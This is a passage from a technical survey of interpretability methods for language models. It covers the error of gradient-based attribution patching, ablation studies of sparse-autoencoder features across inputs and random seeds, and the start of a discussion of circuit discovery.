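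One reason is saturated attention, which resembles the flat part of min(1, 2a). Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and the first scores 6 higher. The softmax gives the first token 99.8% of the attention, and the slope there is about 0.0025. If a patch makes the two scores equal, the gradient predicts that the first token's share will fall by about 0.015. It actually falls by 0.50, more than thirty times as much.

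The other is cancellation. A component might raise the output by 1.00 directly and lower it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

The paper's improved method, AtP\*, addresses both problems. For saturated attention, it recomputes the softmax exactly with the patched values and uses gradients only for the steps after that. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all heads together. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking gradients through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the −0.99, the estimate rises to 1.00, so the component no longer looks negligible. But taking absolute values discards the sign, so this repair can help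 find important components but can't show whether they help or hurt on a given input.

Kramár and colleagues also provide a test for components that the method may have missed. They set aside the components with the largest estimates and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. If effects are roughly additive, the difference estimates the component's own effect, and a statistical test then gives an upper limit on how large an undetected effect could be.

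But when the subsets are spread over many prompts, this limit applies to the average effect. Feature B from the earlier example adds 5 on ten inputs in a thousand, so its average effect is only 0.05, which could easily fall below the limit. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that responded to only one name, and they note that their average measure gives such components little importance. They mainly evaluated whether the method ranks components correctly, not whether it estimates the size of each effect accurately.

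They also found that cancellation depended on the pair of prompts, so the second repair helped less when they averaged over many prompts. Errors that mostly disappear from an average are still present in the estimates for single inputs, so they matter when studying variation.

### Correcting for curvature

Another way to improve the estimate is to keep the next term of the Taylor expansion:

E(x) ≈ z·M′(z) − ½z²·M″(z)

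The curve f(a) = 2a − a² also rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at a = 1, so the first-order estimate is again 0. But its second derivative is −2, so the second-order correction adds the missing 1. For min(1, 2a), the second derivative at a = 1 is also 0, so the correction is 0. The correction helps when the response bends gradually, but not when it has a sharp corner elsewhere on the path.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested this correction on five model families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They compute the second-order term by differentiating the gradient along the direction of the change, which takes one more backward pass. For large changes, they split the path into K steps and correct the estimate at each step, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

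Correcting a gradient estimate for curvature requires the curvature of the whole remaining network. For individual neurons, Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the activation function's curvature instead produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

The table shows some of their results for attention heads. The tasks were naming the right person, completing a range of years with a later year, and recalling a fact. The replacement prompt swapped a name in the first task and had a random token in one position in the other two. The output measure was the log-probability of the correct answer. Each figure is the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

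| Task | Model | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Names | Pythia-410M | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Names | Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Years | GPT-2 small | 44% | 34% | 23% |
| Years | Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Facts | Pythia-410M | 69% | 66% | 64% |
| Facts | Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 43% | 41% |
| Facts | Gemma-2-9B | 61% | 57% | 57% |

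The errors depended more on the task than on the size of the model. They were largest for factual recall, between 42% and 69% in all five models tested on it, and the correction reduced them only slightly. On the names task, the correction worked well except in Pythia-410M, where the change was too large for a single step and the correction more than doubled the error.

Some of this error may not come from the gradient approximation. With enough points, integrated gradients for a single head should converge to the exact effect. But on the name task in Zhang and Wang's Pythia-410M experiment, the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. If curvature were the only cause, more points should have reduced the error. A mismatch between the estimates and the exact reference could also keep the error from shrinking, so the large errors on the factual task are weaker evidence against gradients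 than they first appear.

The size of the second-order term relative to the first gives a warning sign:

R = |½z²·M″(z)| / |z·M′(z)|

In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much. In GPT-2 small, one flagged component was head L4H11, which detects repeated names. Its exact effect on the name task was 0.765, seventh among all heads. Its gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked 27th, so someone who checked only the top 20 gradient estimates would have missed it. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

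### Correcting with a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) starts from the observation that estimation errors on the same prompt often have the same sign. If most estimates are slightly too low, a researcher can measure a few effects exactly to find out by how much, then raise the other estimates.

They tested this on neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, using 100 prompts for each of three tasks. For each layer and prompt, they made 256 exact measurements. They spread 64 of these over neurons with small, medium and large estimates, took the median error, and added it to every estimate they had not checked. They used the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

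The average error was lower than when the same computing time was used only to check the largest estimates. It fell by 17% for names, 26% for facts and 20% for choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The reductions were 11 to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

The sample had to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the result was worse than applying no shift in eight of nine settings. Those components are worth checking for their own sake, but their errors don't resemble those of the other components.

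They also timed the alternatives on 30 prompts per task. Per layer, their method took 1 to 3 seconds and measuring all 14,336 neurons exactly took 53 to 125 seconds. The multi-step second-order correction was meant to replace exact measurement, but for this use it was slower, taking more than 130 seconds to cover only 256 neurons.

A second version of the method uses errors measured on some prompts to correct estimates on others. Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of some attention heads exactly on 50 prompts, computed the mean error of each head's estimates, and used it to correct that head's average effect on 100 new prompts. For factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79% in two Qwen models. For names in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%, probably because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large and the errors were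 not typical.

### Would the errors distort a map of effects?

Suppose a researcher wants to map a feature's effects, that is, to find out on which inputs the feature matters and by how much. If e(x) is the exact effect minus the estimate on input x, the variance of the estimates over inputs is

Var(estimate) = Var(E) + Var(e) − 2·Cov(E, e)

An error that is the same on every input shifts all the estimates equally, so their spread is still correct. If the error varies, the map can show false differences between inputs or hide real ones. Adding a head's mean error to its estimates, as in the second version of Zhang and colleagues' method, can correct the head's global score but doesn't change the differences between inputs.

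We can expect the error to vary because its leading term grows with z². If the slope and curvature stay the same, doubling a feature's activation doubles the estimate and quadruples the error, so the map is least reliable where the feature is most active.

The softmax makes a feature's effect on probability vary more across prompts, and gradient estimates can exaggerate this variation. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the right answer's logit and nothing to any other, and the answer's probability with the feature present is 0.5 on one prompt and 0.999 on another. The exact effects on probability differ by a factor of 60, but the gradient estimates, 0.5 and 0.0020, differ by a factor of 250. For the logit, the gradient estimate is 2 on both prompts, which matches the exact effect. In a test on neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang likewise found a smaller error for the raw logit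 (33%) than for probability or log-probability (41%).

The error also depends on the baseline. For attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7% when the prompts differed by a random token, 16% when the replacement values came from an unrelated prompt, and 18% with zero ablation.

Gradient estimates appear to be more accurate for SAE features. Zhang and Wang compared estimated and exact effects for about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 small, on the name task, and found correlations of 0.9999 and 0.9996. This fits a wider pattern of better estimates for smaller components, since one feature is usually only a small part of the residual stream. Typical errors were 4 to 7% for attention heads but 42 to 45% for the whole stream. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues found total errors of 1.4 to 1.8% of the total effect for neurons, and errors were again largest on factual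 recall.

But a correlation over thousands of features depends mostly on the few with large effects, and it compares different features, whereas a map compares the same feature across inputs. The estimates could rank features almost perfectly and still be wrong about which inputs a given feature matters on. The result also comes from one small model and one task, which did not include the factual prompts where errors for other components were largest.

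Gradient estimates can be much worse when the outcome is the activity of other SAE features. Many SAEs use a TopK rule, which keeps only the k features with the highest positive scores and sets the rest to zero. A small change in scores can replace one active feature with another, so activations jump. Li set single features to zero in Pythia-70M and used gradients to predict how the features of an SAE at the next layer would change. The median error was 74% of the true change for a TopK SAE and 7.5% for a ReLU SAE, where features don't compete to stay active.

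Li reduced the TopK error to 12% by applying the gradient to the scores and then selecting the top features again. Rerunning the layer was still faster, taking 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions at one position, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for Li's method. Reselecting features also made predictions of the model's output worse, even though it made predictions of the activations better. When Li put the predicted activations back into the model on a verb-agreement task, the average error was 0.285 logits with reselection and 0.146 with the ordinary gradient prediction. Measuring the output directly is therefore a better way to find a feature's effect on it.

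### A procedure for mapping one feature

Gradients are useful for choosing features to study, but one feature's effects across inputs should be measured with exact ablations, which need only one extra run per input. The procedure below is a synthesis. Published experiments support some of its steps, but none of the studies above tested the whole sequence.

1. Fix the output measure, the baseline and the token positions before looking at any effects. A reasonable default for an SAE feature is to measure the logit difference, set the feature to zero at every token where it is active, and keep the reconstruction error in both runs. The experiments by Zhang and Nanda and by Delisle and Tan support fixing these choices, because different measures and baselines singled out different components. The particular default is a judgement.

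2. Sample inputs by activation level and context. Take similar numbers of inputs on which the feature is weakly, moderately and strongly active, and include several kinds of text at each level. This step is a proposal. It guards against describing a feature only from the texts where it is most active. To recover the average effect on ordinary text, weight each group by how common it is there. If strongly active inputs are a third of the sample but 1% of ordinary active inputs, they should count for 1% of the average.

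3. If there are many candidate features, screen them by gradient. Estimate the effect of every active feature on every sampled input, then rank the features by their largest absolute estimate as well as by their mean. Kramár and colleagues' results support using gradients as a first filter. Ranking by the largest estimate is an addition, meant to catch features that matter on only a few inputs.

4. Check a subset exactly. Include the largest estimates and a random sample from each activation level, with some estimates close to zero. Zhang and colleagues' experiments support combining the two kinds of check, although they sampled across components on one prompt and not across inputs for one feature. Once a feature has been chosen for mapping, ablate it exactly on every sampled input.

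5. Group the inputs by effect. Sort them by exact effect, read those at both ends and in the middle, and look for a property that separates them, such as whether the prompt asks a question. That property has to come from the input and not from the ablated run, as in Fu and Slough's definition of a conditional effect. Searching for groups in this way is a proposal.

6. Test the grouping on fresh inputs. Write down the property and the mean effect in each group, collect new inputs in the same way, and assign them to groups before ablating anything. Then compare the group predictions with a single overall mean from the original sample:

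   share explained = 1 − Σ(E − group mean)² / Σ(E − overall mean)²

This applies ordinary statistical practice to ablation effects. Suppose the mean effects on the original inputs were 2 for questions, 0 for statements and 1 overall. If two new questions have effects of 1.5 and 2.5 and two new statements have effects of 0, the squared errors sum to 0.5 when the group means are used as predictions and 4.5 when the overall mean is used. The share explained is therefore 1 − 0.5/4.5, or about 0.89. With a realistic number of inputs, a share near zero would mean that the grouping predicts no better than the global score.

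## Experiments that ablate the same feature in many contexts

The change in the right answer's logit when a feature is ablated shows how much the feature matters to that answer, but not its effect on other tokens. Hoang and colleagues record the change in every logit, so they can check whether a feature promotes the same tokens each time it is active. They call their method Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) and have applied it to thousands of SAE features.

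### Comparing changes in every logit

FEGA ablates one feature at the position where the model predicts the answer and uses the SAE's full reconstruction as the comparison. The experiments used Gemma-2-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so each ablation produces a vector Δ of about 256,000 changes. Hoang and colleagues keep at most 64 prompts per feature, all of them prompts on which the feature is active. They split each vector into its length m, which is the size of the effect, and its direction v:

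m = ‖Δ‖  and  v = Δ / m

For n prompts, the directional agreement is the average over all pairs of different prompts i and k:

C = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ vᵢ · vₖ

Each product vᵢ · vₖ is the cosine of the angle between two effects. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. (Reversing the order of subtraction would leave these cosines unchanged.)

Suppose removing the feature changes only the logits of "France" and "Japan", by (−2, 0) on the first prompt, (−0.2, 0) on the second and (0, −2) on the third. The directions are (−1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so the pairwise cosines are 1, 0 and 0, and C is 1/3. The second effect is a tenth the size of the first, but this doesn't affect C. If the third effect were (2, 0) instead, the cosines would be 1, −1 and −1 and C would be −1/3, even though all three effects would lie on one line.

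A low C can therefore have several causes. FEGA tests for them in a fixed order and keeps the first description that fits:

1. One shared direction: C is at least 0.8, as when every two effects are about 37 degrees apart.
2. An axis with two signs: the effects lie close to one line, with at least 15% of the prompts on each side.
3. Several modes: the effects fall into two to four clusters. Each cluster holds at least 10% of the prompts and has a C of at least 0.7, and the clusters stay much the same when some prompts are left out.
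4. A low-dimensional space: two, three, four or eight directions capture at least 90% of the summed squared lengths of the vectors v. FEGA also accepts a feature whose effects vary around an average direction in only two to four dimensions.

If none of these fits, FEGA applies looser versions of the same tests, and labels the effects diffuse if they spread over many dimensions. If a feature fails these tests too, FEGA labels its geometry undefined. FEGA does not classify a feature at all if fewer than eight prompts give a nonzero effect.

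### Features for copying and features for facts

Hoang and colleagues expected the pattern to depend on what a feature does. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as which country a city is in. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying an earlier word, on whatever the prompt contains.

The researchers used four tasks to look for pointer-like features. In the first, a random string of words appears twice, and the model must copy the word that followed it the first time. In the second, the prompt assigns labels to sets of words, and the model must find the set that is present and give its label. The third uses invented rules about made-up categories. In the fourth, the model translates single words, which is a mixed case because it also requires knowledge of the foreign word. They kept features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and, in at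 least 90% of the groups of related prompts, on at least 90% of the questions.

For value-like features, they used questions about cities. They trained a mask to select features whose values, when copied from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris, change the model's answer about which country Paris is in from "France" to "Japan" without changing its answers to other questions about Paris.

All the features came from a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE or a Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE, each placed after layer 12. The Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE applies its limit on active features across a batch of tokens and learns small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The table gives the labels for features with enough usable prompts.

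| Features | Number | Undefined | Diffuse | Low-dimensional | One direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all SAEs | 239 | 159 | 74 | 3 | 3 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 4,760 | 1,860 | 1,078 | 5 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 441 | 277 | 424 | 14 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 759 | 452 | 530 | 6 |

The other 26 value-like features had an axis or several modes. The low-dimensional column includes a few features with only weak evidence for a single line.

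Features with one shared direction were rare in both groups. They made up 1.3% of pointer-like features and 0.2% of value-like ones, but three cases are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference. Low-dimensional effects differed more clearly between the groups. They occurred in 14% of the value-like features in the ReLU SAE, 36% in the TopK SAE and 30% in the Matryoshka SAE, but in only about 1% of the pointer-like features.

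Some features appear more than once among the 239 pointer-like cases, because the same feature can pass the selection for more than one task. The overlap Hoang and colleagues report for the TopK SAE implies that four of its five features for copying were also among its nine for labels. The value-like figures exclude 8,750 features that the mask selected but that had too few usable prompts.

### Large effects with no shared direction

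The pointer-like features clearly mattered to the tasks. Hoang and colleagues took examples the model had answered correctly and ablated all the features selected for a task at once. They also ablated random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features were active. The table shows the remaining accuracy, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
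|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Labels | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Rules | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

Removing nine features from the TopK SAE reduced accuracy on labels from 100% to 18.4%, yet the effects of these features have no consistent direction.

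One reason is that the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose a copying feature adds 2 to the logit of whichever word the model has to copy and doesn't change the other logits. Its effect is in the "apple" direction in one prompt and the "car" direction in the next, so C is 0 if every prompt has a different answer. Yet the feature always adds 2 to the right answer's logit, so its importance, as defined at the start, doesn't vary.

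Conversely, a feature can have a C of 1 even though its importance varies a thousandfold. An example is a feature that always lowers the logit of "France", but by 0.01 on most prompts and by 10 on a few. FEGA separately flags features whose effect sizes have a standard deviation greater than their mean. The labels in the first table therefore describe which tokens a feature affects, but give little information about how much it matters from one input to the next.

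The joint ablations can't settle that question either, because they remove a whole set at once. A set can be essential even if each of its members matters only on some prompts, or if the members can replace one another.

Effect size seems easier to predict than direction. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) describes 303 ablations of 57 SAE features in Pythia-410M. The measure of effect was the KL divergence, which expresses how far the whole set of output probabilities moves. The feature's activation alone ranked the 303 effects fairly well, with a correlation of 0.896. The correlation rose to 0.997 for a prediction that also used the model's local sensitivity:

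predicted effect = ½ Δhᵀ G Δh

Here Δh is the change to the residual stream, and the matrix G describes how quickly the output probabilities respond to movement in each direction on that prompt. The correlations pool different features, with about five contexts for each, so they partly reflect differences between features. They also don't depend on which tokens gained or lost probability.

### How much weight the labels can bear

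Two thirds of the pointer-like cases and more than half of the eligible value-like features have undefined geometry. These features are not necessarily random. A feature with an agreement of 0.75 misses the threshold for one direction and may miss the other thresholds too, but it is far more consistent than a feature with an agreement of 0.1. Hoang and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to the unlabelled features.

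One-direction features are rare however we treat the undefined features. With all undefined features left out, one-direction features make up 3 of the 80 pointer-like cases, and 5 of 2,955, 14 of 726 and 6 of 991 value-like features in the three SAEs, which is less than 4% in every group. The labels don't measure how far the other features are from being one-direction.

Some features could miss the stronger labels for reasons that matter little in practice. Suppose a feature's effects lie exactly on one line in 64 prompts but have the opposite sign in five of them. C is then 0.71, which is too low for the feature to count as having one direction, and five prompts are too few for it to count as an axis with two signs. FEGA would give it a weaker label, even though its effect has the same direction in 59 of the 64 prompts.

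FEGA removes the size of each effect before it compares directions, so tiny effects count as much as large ones. If a feature has large, perfectly aligned effects on 30 prompts and negligible effects in unrelated directions on the other 34, C is only about 0.22, even though the feature acts consistently wherever its effect is large. To find such cases, a researcher could weight each pair of prompts by the size of its effects, or recompute C for only the prompts with the largest effects.

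A large vocabulary can also make a consistent effect look inconsistent. Suppose removing a feature always lowers the logit of "France" by 1.5, and also moves each of the 256,000 logits by about 0.01 in a pattern unrelated across prompts. The consistent part has a squared length of 2.25, and the changing part has a squared length of 256,000 × 0.0001 = 25.6. The cosine between the effects on two prompts is therefore about 2.25 / 27.85, or 0.08, even though the effect on "France" alone is the same on every prompt. Conversely, adding the same amount to every logit can raise C without changing any probability.

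Comparing prompts with the same answer would remove some of these difficulties. FEGA's pointer-like features might look more orderly if C were an average over such prompts. Guo and colleagues group prompts by task, answer and length in their experiments. They also found some consistency across prompts. When they chose sets of features by their estimated effects and ablated them on held-out prompts, the average effects were larger than for sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights.

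The study is also limited to one layer of one small model and to highly structured prompts. Hoang and colleagues note that measuring at the output combines the effects of all the later layers. A feature might have a simple effect on the next layer that becomes scattered only between there and the logits.

### Features for names

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small on the name-identification task described earlier, where the relevant groups of prompts are known in advance. Munigety used 16 possible names and trained a small SAE of 1,024 features on the model's activations at the final token in layer 9. For every name, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much less active when it was the repeated, wrong one.

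Munigety ablated ten of these features one at a time. When a feature's preferred name was the right answer, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by an average of 0.67, from about 3.8. On other prompts it barely changed. These are conditional effects, and averaging within each group of prompts explains the variation well because the groups are based on what the feature represents. If each of the 16 names is the answer equally often, the global mean effect is about 0.67 / 16 = 0.04.

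The features differed greatly in importance on their own prompts, with a drop of 1.16 for Jane's feature and 0.30 for Eve's. Features that distinguished more sharply between the right and wrong roles tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56). Ten features are too few to rule out chance, but the result doesn't support choosing features by how selective they look.

Munigety then ablated up to fifteen features together. The average logit difference fell from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98.4% of the prompts correctly. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways for the task. The result is weaker evidence for redundancy than it seems, because most of the fifteen features favor names other than the answer to a given prompt, so the experiment removes perhaps one or two features that matter on each prompt. A loss of 0.67 from a logit difference of 3.7 would seldom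 change the answer even if nothing compensated for it. Hoang and colleagues' joint ablations are a stricter test, since their features are active on nearly every prompt of the task.

Rewording the prompts had a larger effect. The original prompts said that two people went somewhere and one of them gave an object to the other. In the new version, they arrived somewhere and "it was" one of them who handed the object over. The features' activations were only 10 to 20% lower, but the average drop from ablating them shrank from 0.89 to 0.42. The drop shrank from 0.92 to 0.74 for Mary's feature and from 0.85 to 0.08 for Sid's.

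Some of these differences may be noise, since the drop for Sid's feature was 0.34, not 0.85, in Munigety's other test on the original kind of prompt. But a slightly weaker activation alone can hardly explain the loss of nine tenths of an effect. The name-copying head L9H9 had almost the same effect with both wordings. Patching it restored 102% of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts before the change and 96% after it. The model apparently kept using the same head, while the SAE's features became less informative about what the model was doing.

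This may be because Munigety had trained the SAE only on the original wording. Fifteen of the name features also explained only 31% of the activation's variance, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE. When Munigety tried new names, the most active features were ones that had not stood out before. One responded most strongly to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate alike.

### Features for single words

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) took a broader sample in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They searched 3.9 million SAE features in six models for those that respond to a single word and its variants. For these features, it is clear in advance which logit an ablation should lower.

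One study ablated each single-word feature it had found at every position where the feature was active in 4,096 passages of web text. It then averaged the change in the logit of the feature's word over those positions. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, ablating single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating random features with similar activation.

The effects were often small. Ablating a feature for a number or digit lowered that token's logit by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.22 for function words such as "the" and 0.06 for nouns. Only 13% of the noun features changed their word's logit by more than 0.1. Liu and Deng reported much larger effects, but they tested each feature only on the prompt where it was most active, which would tend to give larger effects. They also used different features and models.

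The average drop also varied with depth. With one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Ablations in early layers disrupted later layers' computations more, although an early layer also has more layers after it to disrupt.

Because Cho and colleagues averaged over positions, their figures don't show how much a feature's effect varies. Their choice of logit also limits the result. A single-word feature is active on the word itself, but at that position the model is predicting the next token, which is usually a different word. The experiment therefore shows that the feature promotes its own word, but it provides much less evidence about whether the model needed the feature for its actual prediction.

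### Would another dictionary give the same effects?

Cho and colleagues also compared SAEs from different sources on the same model. In the last quarter of Gemma-3-1B's layers, ablating single-word features lowered the word's logit by 0.229 on average with a BatchTopK SAE and by 0.043 with one from GemmaScope, a public collection. In Gemma-2-2B the order was reversed, with drops of 0.182 for BatchTopK and 0.262 for GemmaScope. Each comparison used a single model, so the differences must come from the SAEs and from which features the search found in them.

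Cho and colleagues tried to find the cause by changing only the function that decides which features are active. In that test the difference went the opposite way from their main comparison, so they suspect some other part of the training. (Their largest contrast is between GemmaScope and LlamaScope, but in most of their experiments the LlamaScope SAEs also belong to different models.)

Even SAEs trained identically can differ if they start from different random seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7 between decoder directions) in about 75% of the other SAEs. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that in models including Gemma 3 and Llama, fewer than 4% of features had a unique match in an SAE with another seed. The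 reproducibility of features evidently depends a great deal on the model and the training.

Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the effects directly, though in vision encoders, which turn an image into one vector for each patch. In each setting, Li trained five SAEs with different seeds, sampled 128 features from each and matched them with features in the other four. Li then ablated the two features of a pair separately on the same images and compared the changes in the encoder's output:

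error = Σ‖change from the match − change from the original‖² / Σ‖change from the original‖²

A pair passed if its error was at most 0.25. For two changes of equal overall size, this requires a cosine of at least 0.875.

| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

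No pair passed when Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed random, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. A lenient test therefore does not explain the passes. Halving the dictionary size raised the share of pairs that passed from 41% to 70% in the same layer of the same encoder, although Li had developed the test on the larger SAEs from that layer.

A pair can fail because the two features are active in different places. Li measures how far apart their contributions are at the layer where the ablation takes place:

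layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine of the two features' activations across all image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall activation. If the directions are identical and the features are equally active overall, c and r are both 1, but a ρ of 0.8 still gives a layer error of 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is above the limit. Li found that the layer error predicted the result of the full test for about 99% of pairs.

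Li tested whether a feature in one SAE is split among several in another by fitting a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features to each original feature. This added only 41 to 65 passes per setting, out of 2,560 pairs. Gerasimov and colleagues, however, found that GPT-2 features that rarely recur lie in a space of directions that does recur across seeds. The findings are compatible because a second SAE can contain the right directions without activating them on the same inputs in the same proportions.

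Unstable features, which don't recur when the seed changes, also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for the unstable ones being active less often, and removing the unstable ones still damaged GPT-2's predictions less. Large effects are therefore more likely than small ones to recur with a different seed, although this experiment measured the effects of groups of features, not the pattern of any one feature's effects.

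### Separating the model from the dictionary

Variation in a feature's causal importance can come from both the model and the SAE that defines the feature. The model determines the activation h and how the output responds when h changes, while the SAE determines the feature's direction dⱼ and how strongly it is active on each input, zⱼ(x). A researcher could isolate the model's response by subtracting the same amount of dⱼ from h on every input. Any remaining variation would come from changes in the model's sensitivity to that direction.

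Munigety's name features show why this doesn't fully answer the question. The new wording hardly changed their activations and didn't change their directions, so most of the fall in their effects came from a change in how the model responded to them. But the directions depended on the SAE, which had learned them from the old wording. An SAE trained on both wordings might have found a direction for each name whose effect stayed the same, as the effect of L9H9 did.

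The dictionary clearly accounts for a non-negligible share of the variation. Hoang and colleagues compared two SAEs on the same layer of the same model, using the task with invented rules. The model still answered 71.3% of the examples correctly after they removed 78 features of the ReLU SAE, but only 17.9% after they removed 20 features of the Matryoshka SAE. The model's share can't be negligible either, because an SAE can't make later layers respond differently to the same change.

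Measuring the same inputs with several SAEs would give a rough estimate of how much of the variation in a feature's effect is shared between them. Suppose two matched features, one from each of two SAEs, have effects E and E′ on each input. Suppose also that each effect is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, and that the independent parts have equal variance. The correlation between E and E′ across inputs is then the shared fraction of the variance. A correlation of 0.7 would mean that 70% of the variation is common to both SAEs and 30% is specific to one. This is a proposal, but Li's test is close to it. A pair of features that passes Li's test must have similar effects on the images where those effects are large, so the seed can't explain most of the pattern.

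Agreement between seeds still doesn't prove that a pattern comes from the model, because SAEs with the same design can share the same flaw. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found an example in a toy model that stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions. The SAE learned one feature for each pair, and since activations can't be negative, the feature was active for only one of the two concepts. Ablating it had no effect when the other concept was present, although the model represented that concept too. This happened for two of 22 concepts in a well-trained SAE. Retraining with a new seed could well give the same result, so a test of whether variation comes from the model should also include SAEs of different designs.

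## Circuits found for single examples and circuits found for a task

Researchers can avoid depending on an SAE's dictionary by studying the parts a model already has. In circuit discovery, they look for the attention heads, the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that contain its neurons) and the connections between them that carry out a behaviour. They usually average over many examples of a task and report one circuit. Like a global score for a feature, the averaged circuit may describe few of the examples well.

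### From edge scores to a circuit

Each connection, or edge, runs from one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Many later studies use the procedure that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) describe in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*:

1. Collect pairs of prompts. The clean prompt "The keys on the cabinet" calls for a plural verb, and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet" calls for a singular one. The output measure M could be the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs.
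2. Score every edge on every pair. The score estimates how much M would change if the edge carried its value from the corrupted prompt. Most methods get this estimate from gradients, as in attribution patching.
3. Average each edge's scores over the dataset.
4. Keep the edges whose averages are furthest from zero, and remove any that don't connect to the rest of the circuit.
5. Run the model on the clean prompts with every edge outside the circuit set to its corrupted value, and compare the result with the full model.

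The comparison in step 5 gives the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = [M(circuit, clean) − M(corrupted)] / [M(full model, clean) − M(corrupted)]

Suppose M is 0.5 for the full model on the clean prompt, −0.3 on the corrupted prompt, and 0.38 when only the circuit receives the clean prompt. Faithfulness is then 0.68 / 0.8 = 0.85. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and one that recovers nothing scores 0, but the ratio can also be negative or greater than 1. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that reach 0.85 with only 1 to 2% of the edges.

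Because step 3 averages the scores before step 4 discards their signs, an edge drops out of the circuit if its positive and negative effects cancel out, as feature C's do in the earlier example.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small varies across prompts. They used two tasks, name identification and completing a range of years, and computed the effects exactly by patching every edge on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. When they used a simple gradient estimate instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

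The average can be reliable despite this much variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 1,000 independent prompts gives a standard error of less than 2% of the mean. But an edge is either in the circuit or out of it, so small errors in the average scores can change the circuit a lot if many edges score close to the cutoff.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

Hanna and colleagues' scoring method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It moves the model's input in a straight line from the corrupted prompt's embeddings to the clean prompt's, and averages the gradient along the way. For a single activation a on an edge:

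EAP-IG score = (total change in a) × (average gradient)

This differs from the integrated gradients described earlier, which change one component and hold everything else fixed. Here the whole input moves, so a may change quickly on one part of the path and slowly on another. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the score should take this into account. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies the gradient on each segment of the path by the change in a on that segment:

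conductance score = Σ (gradient on segment k) × (change in a on segment k)

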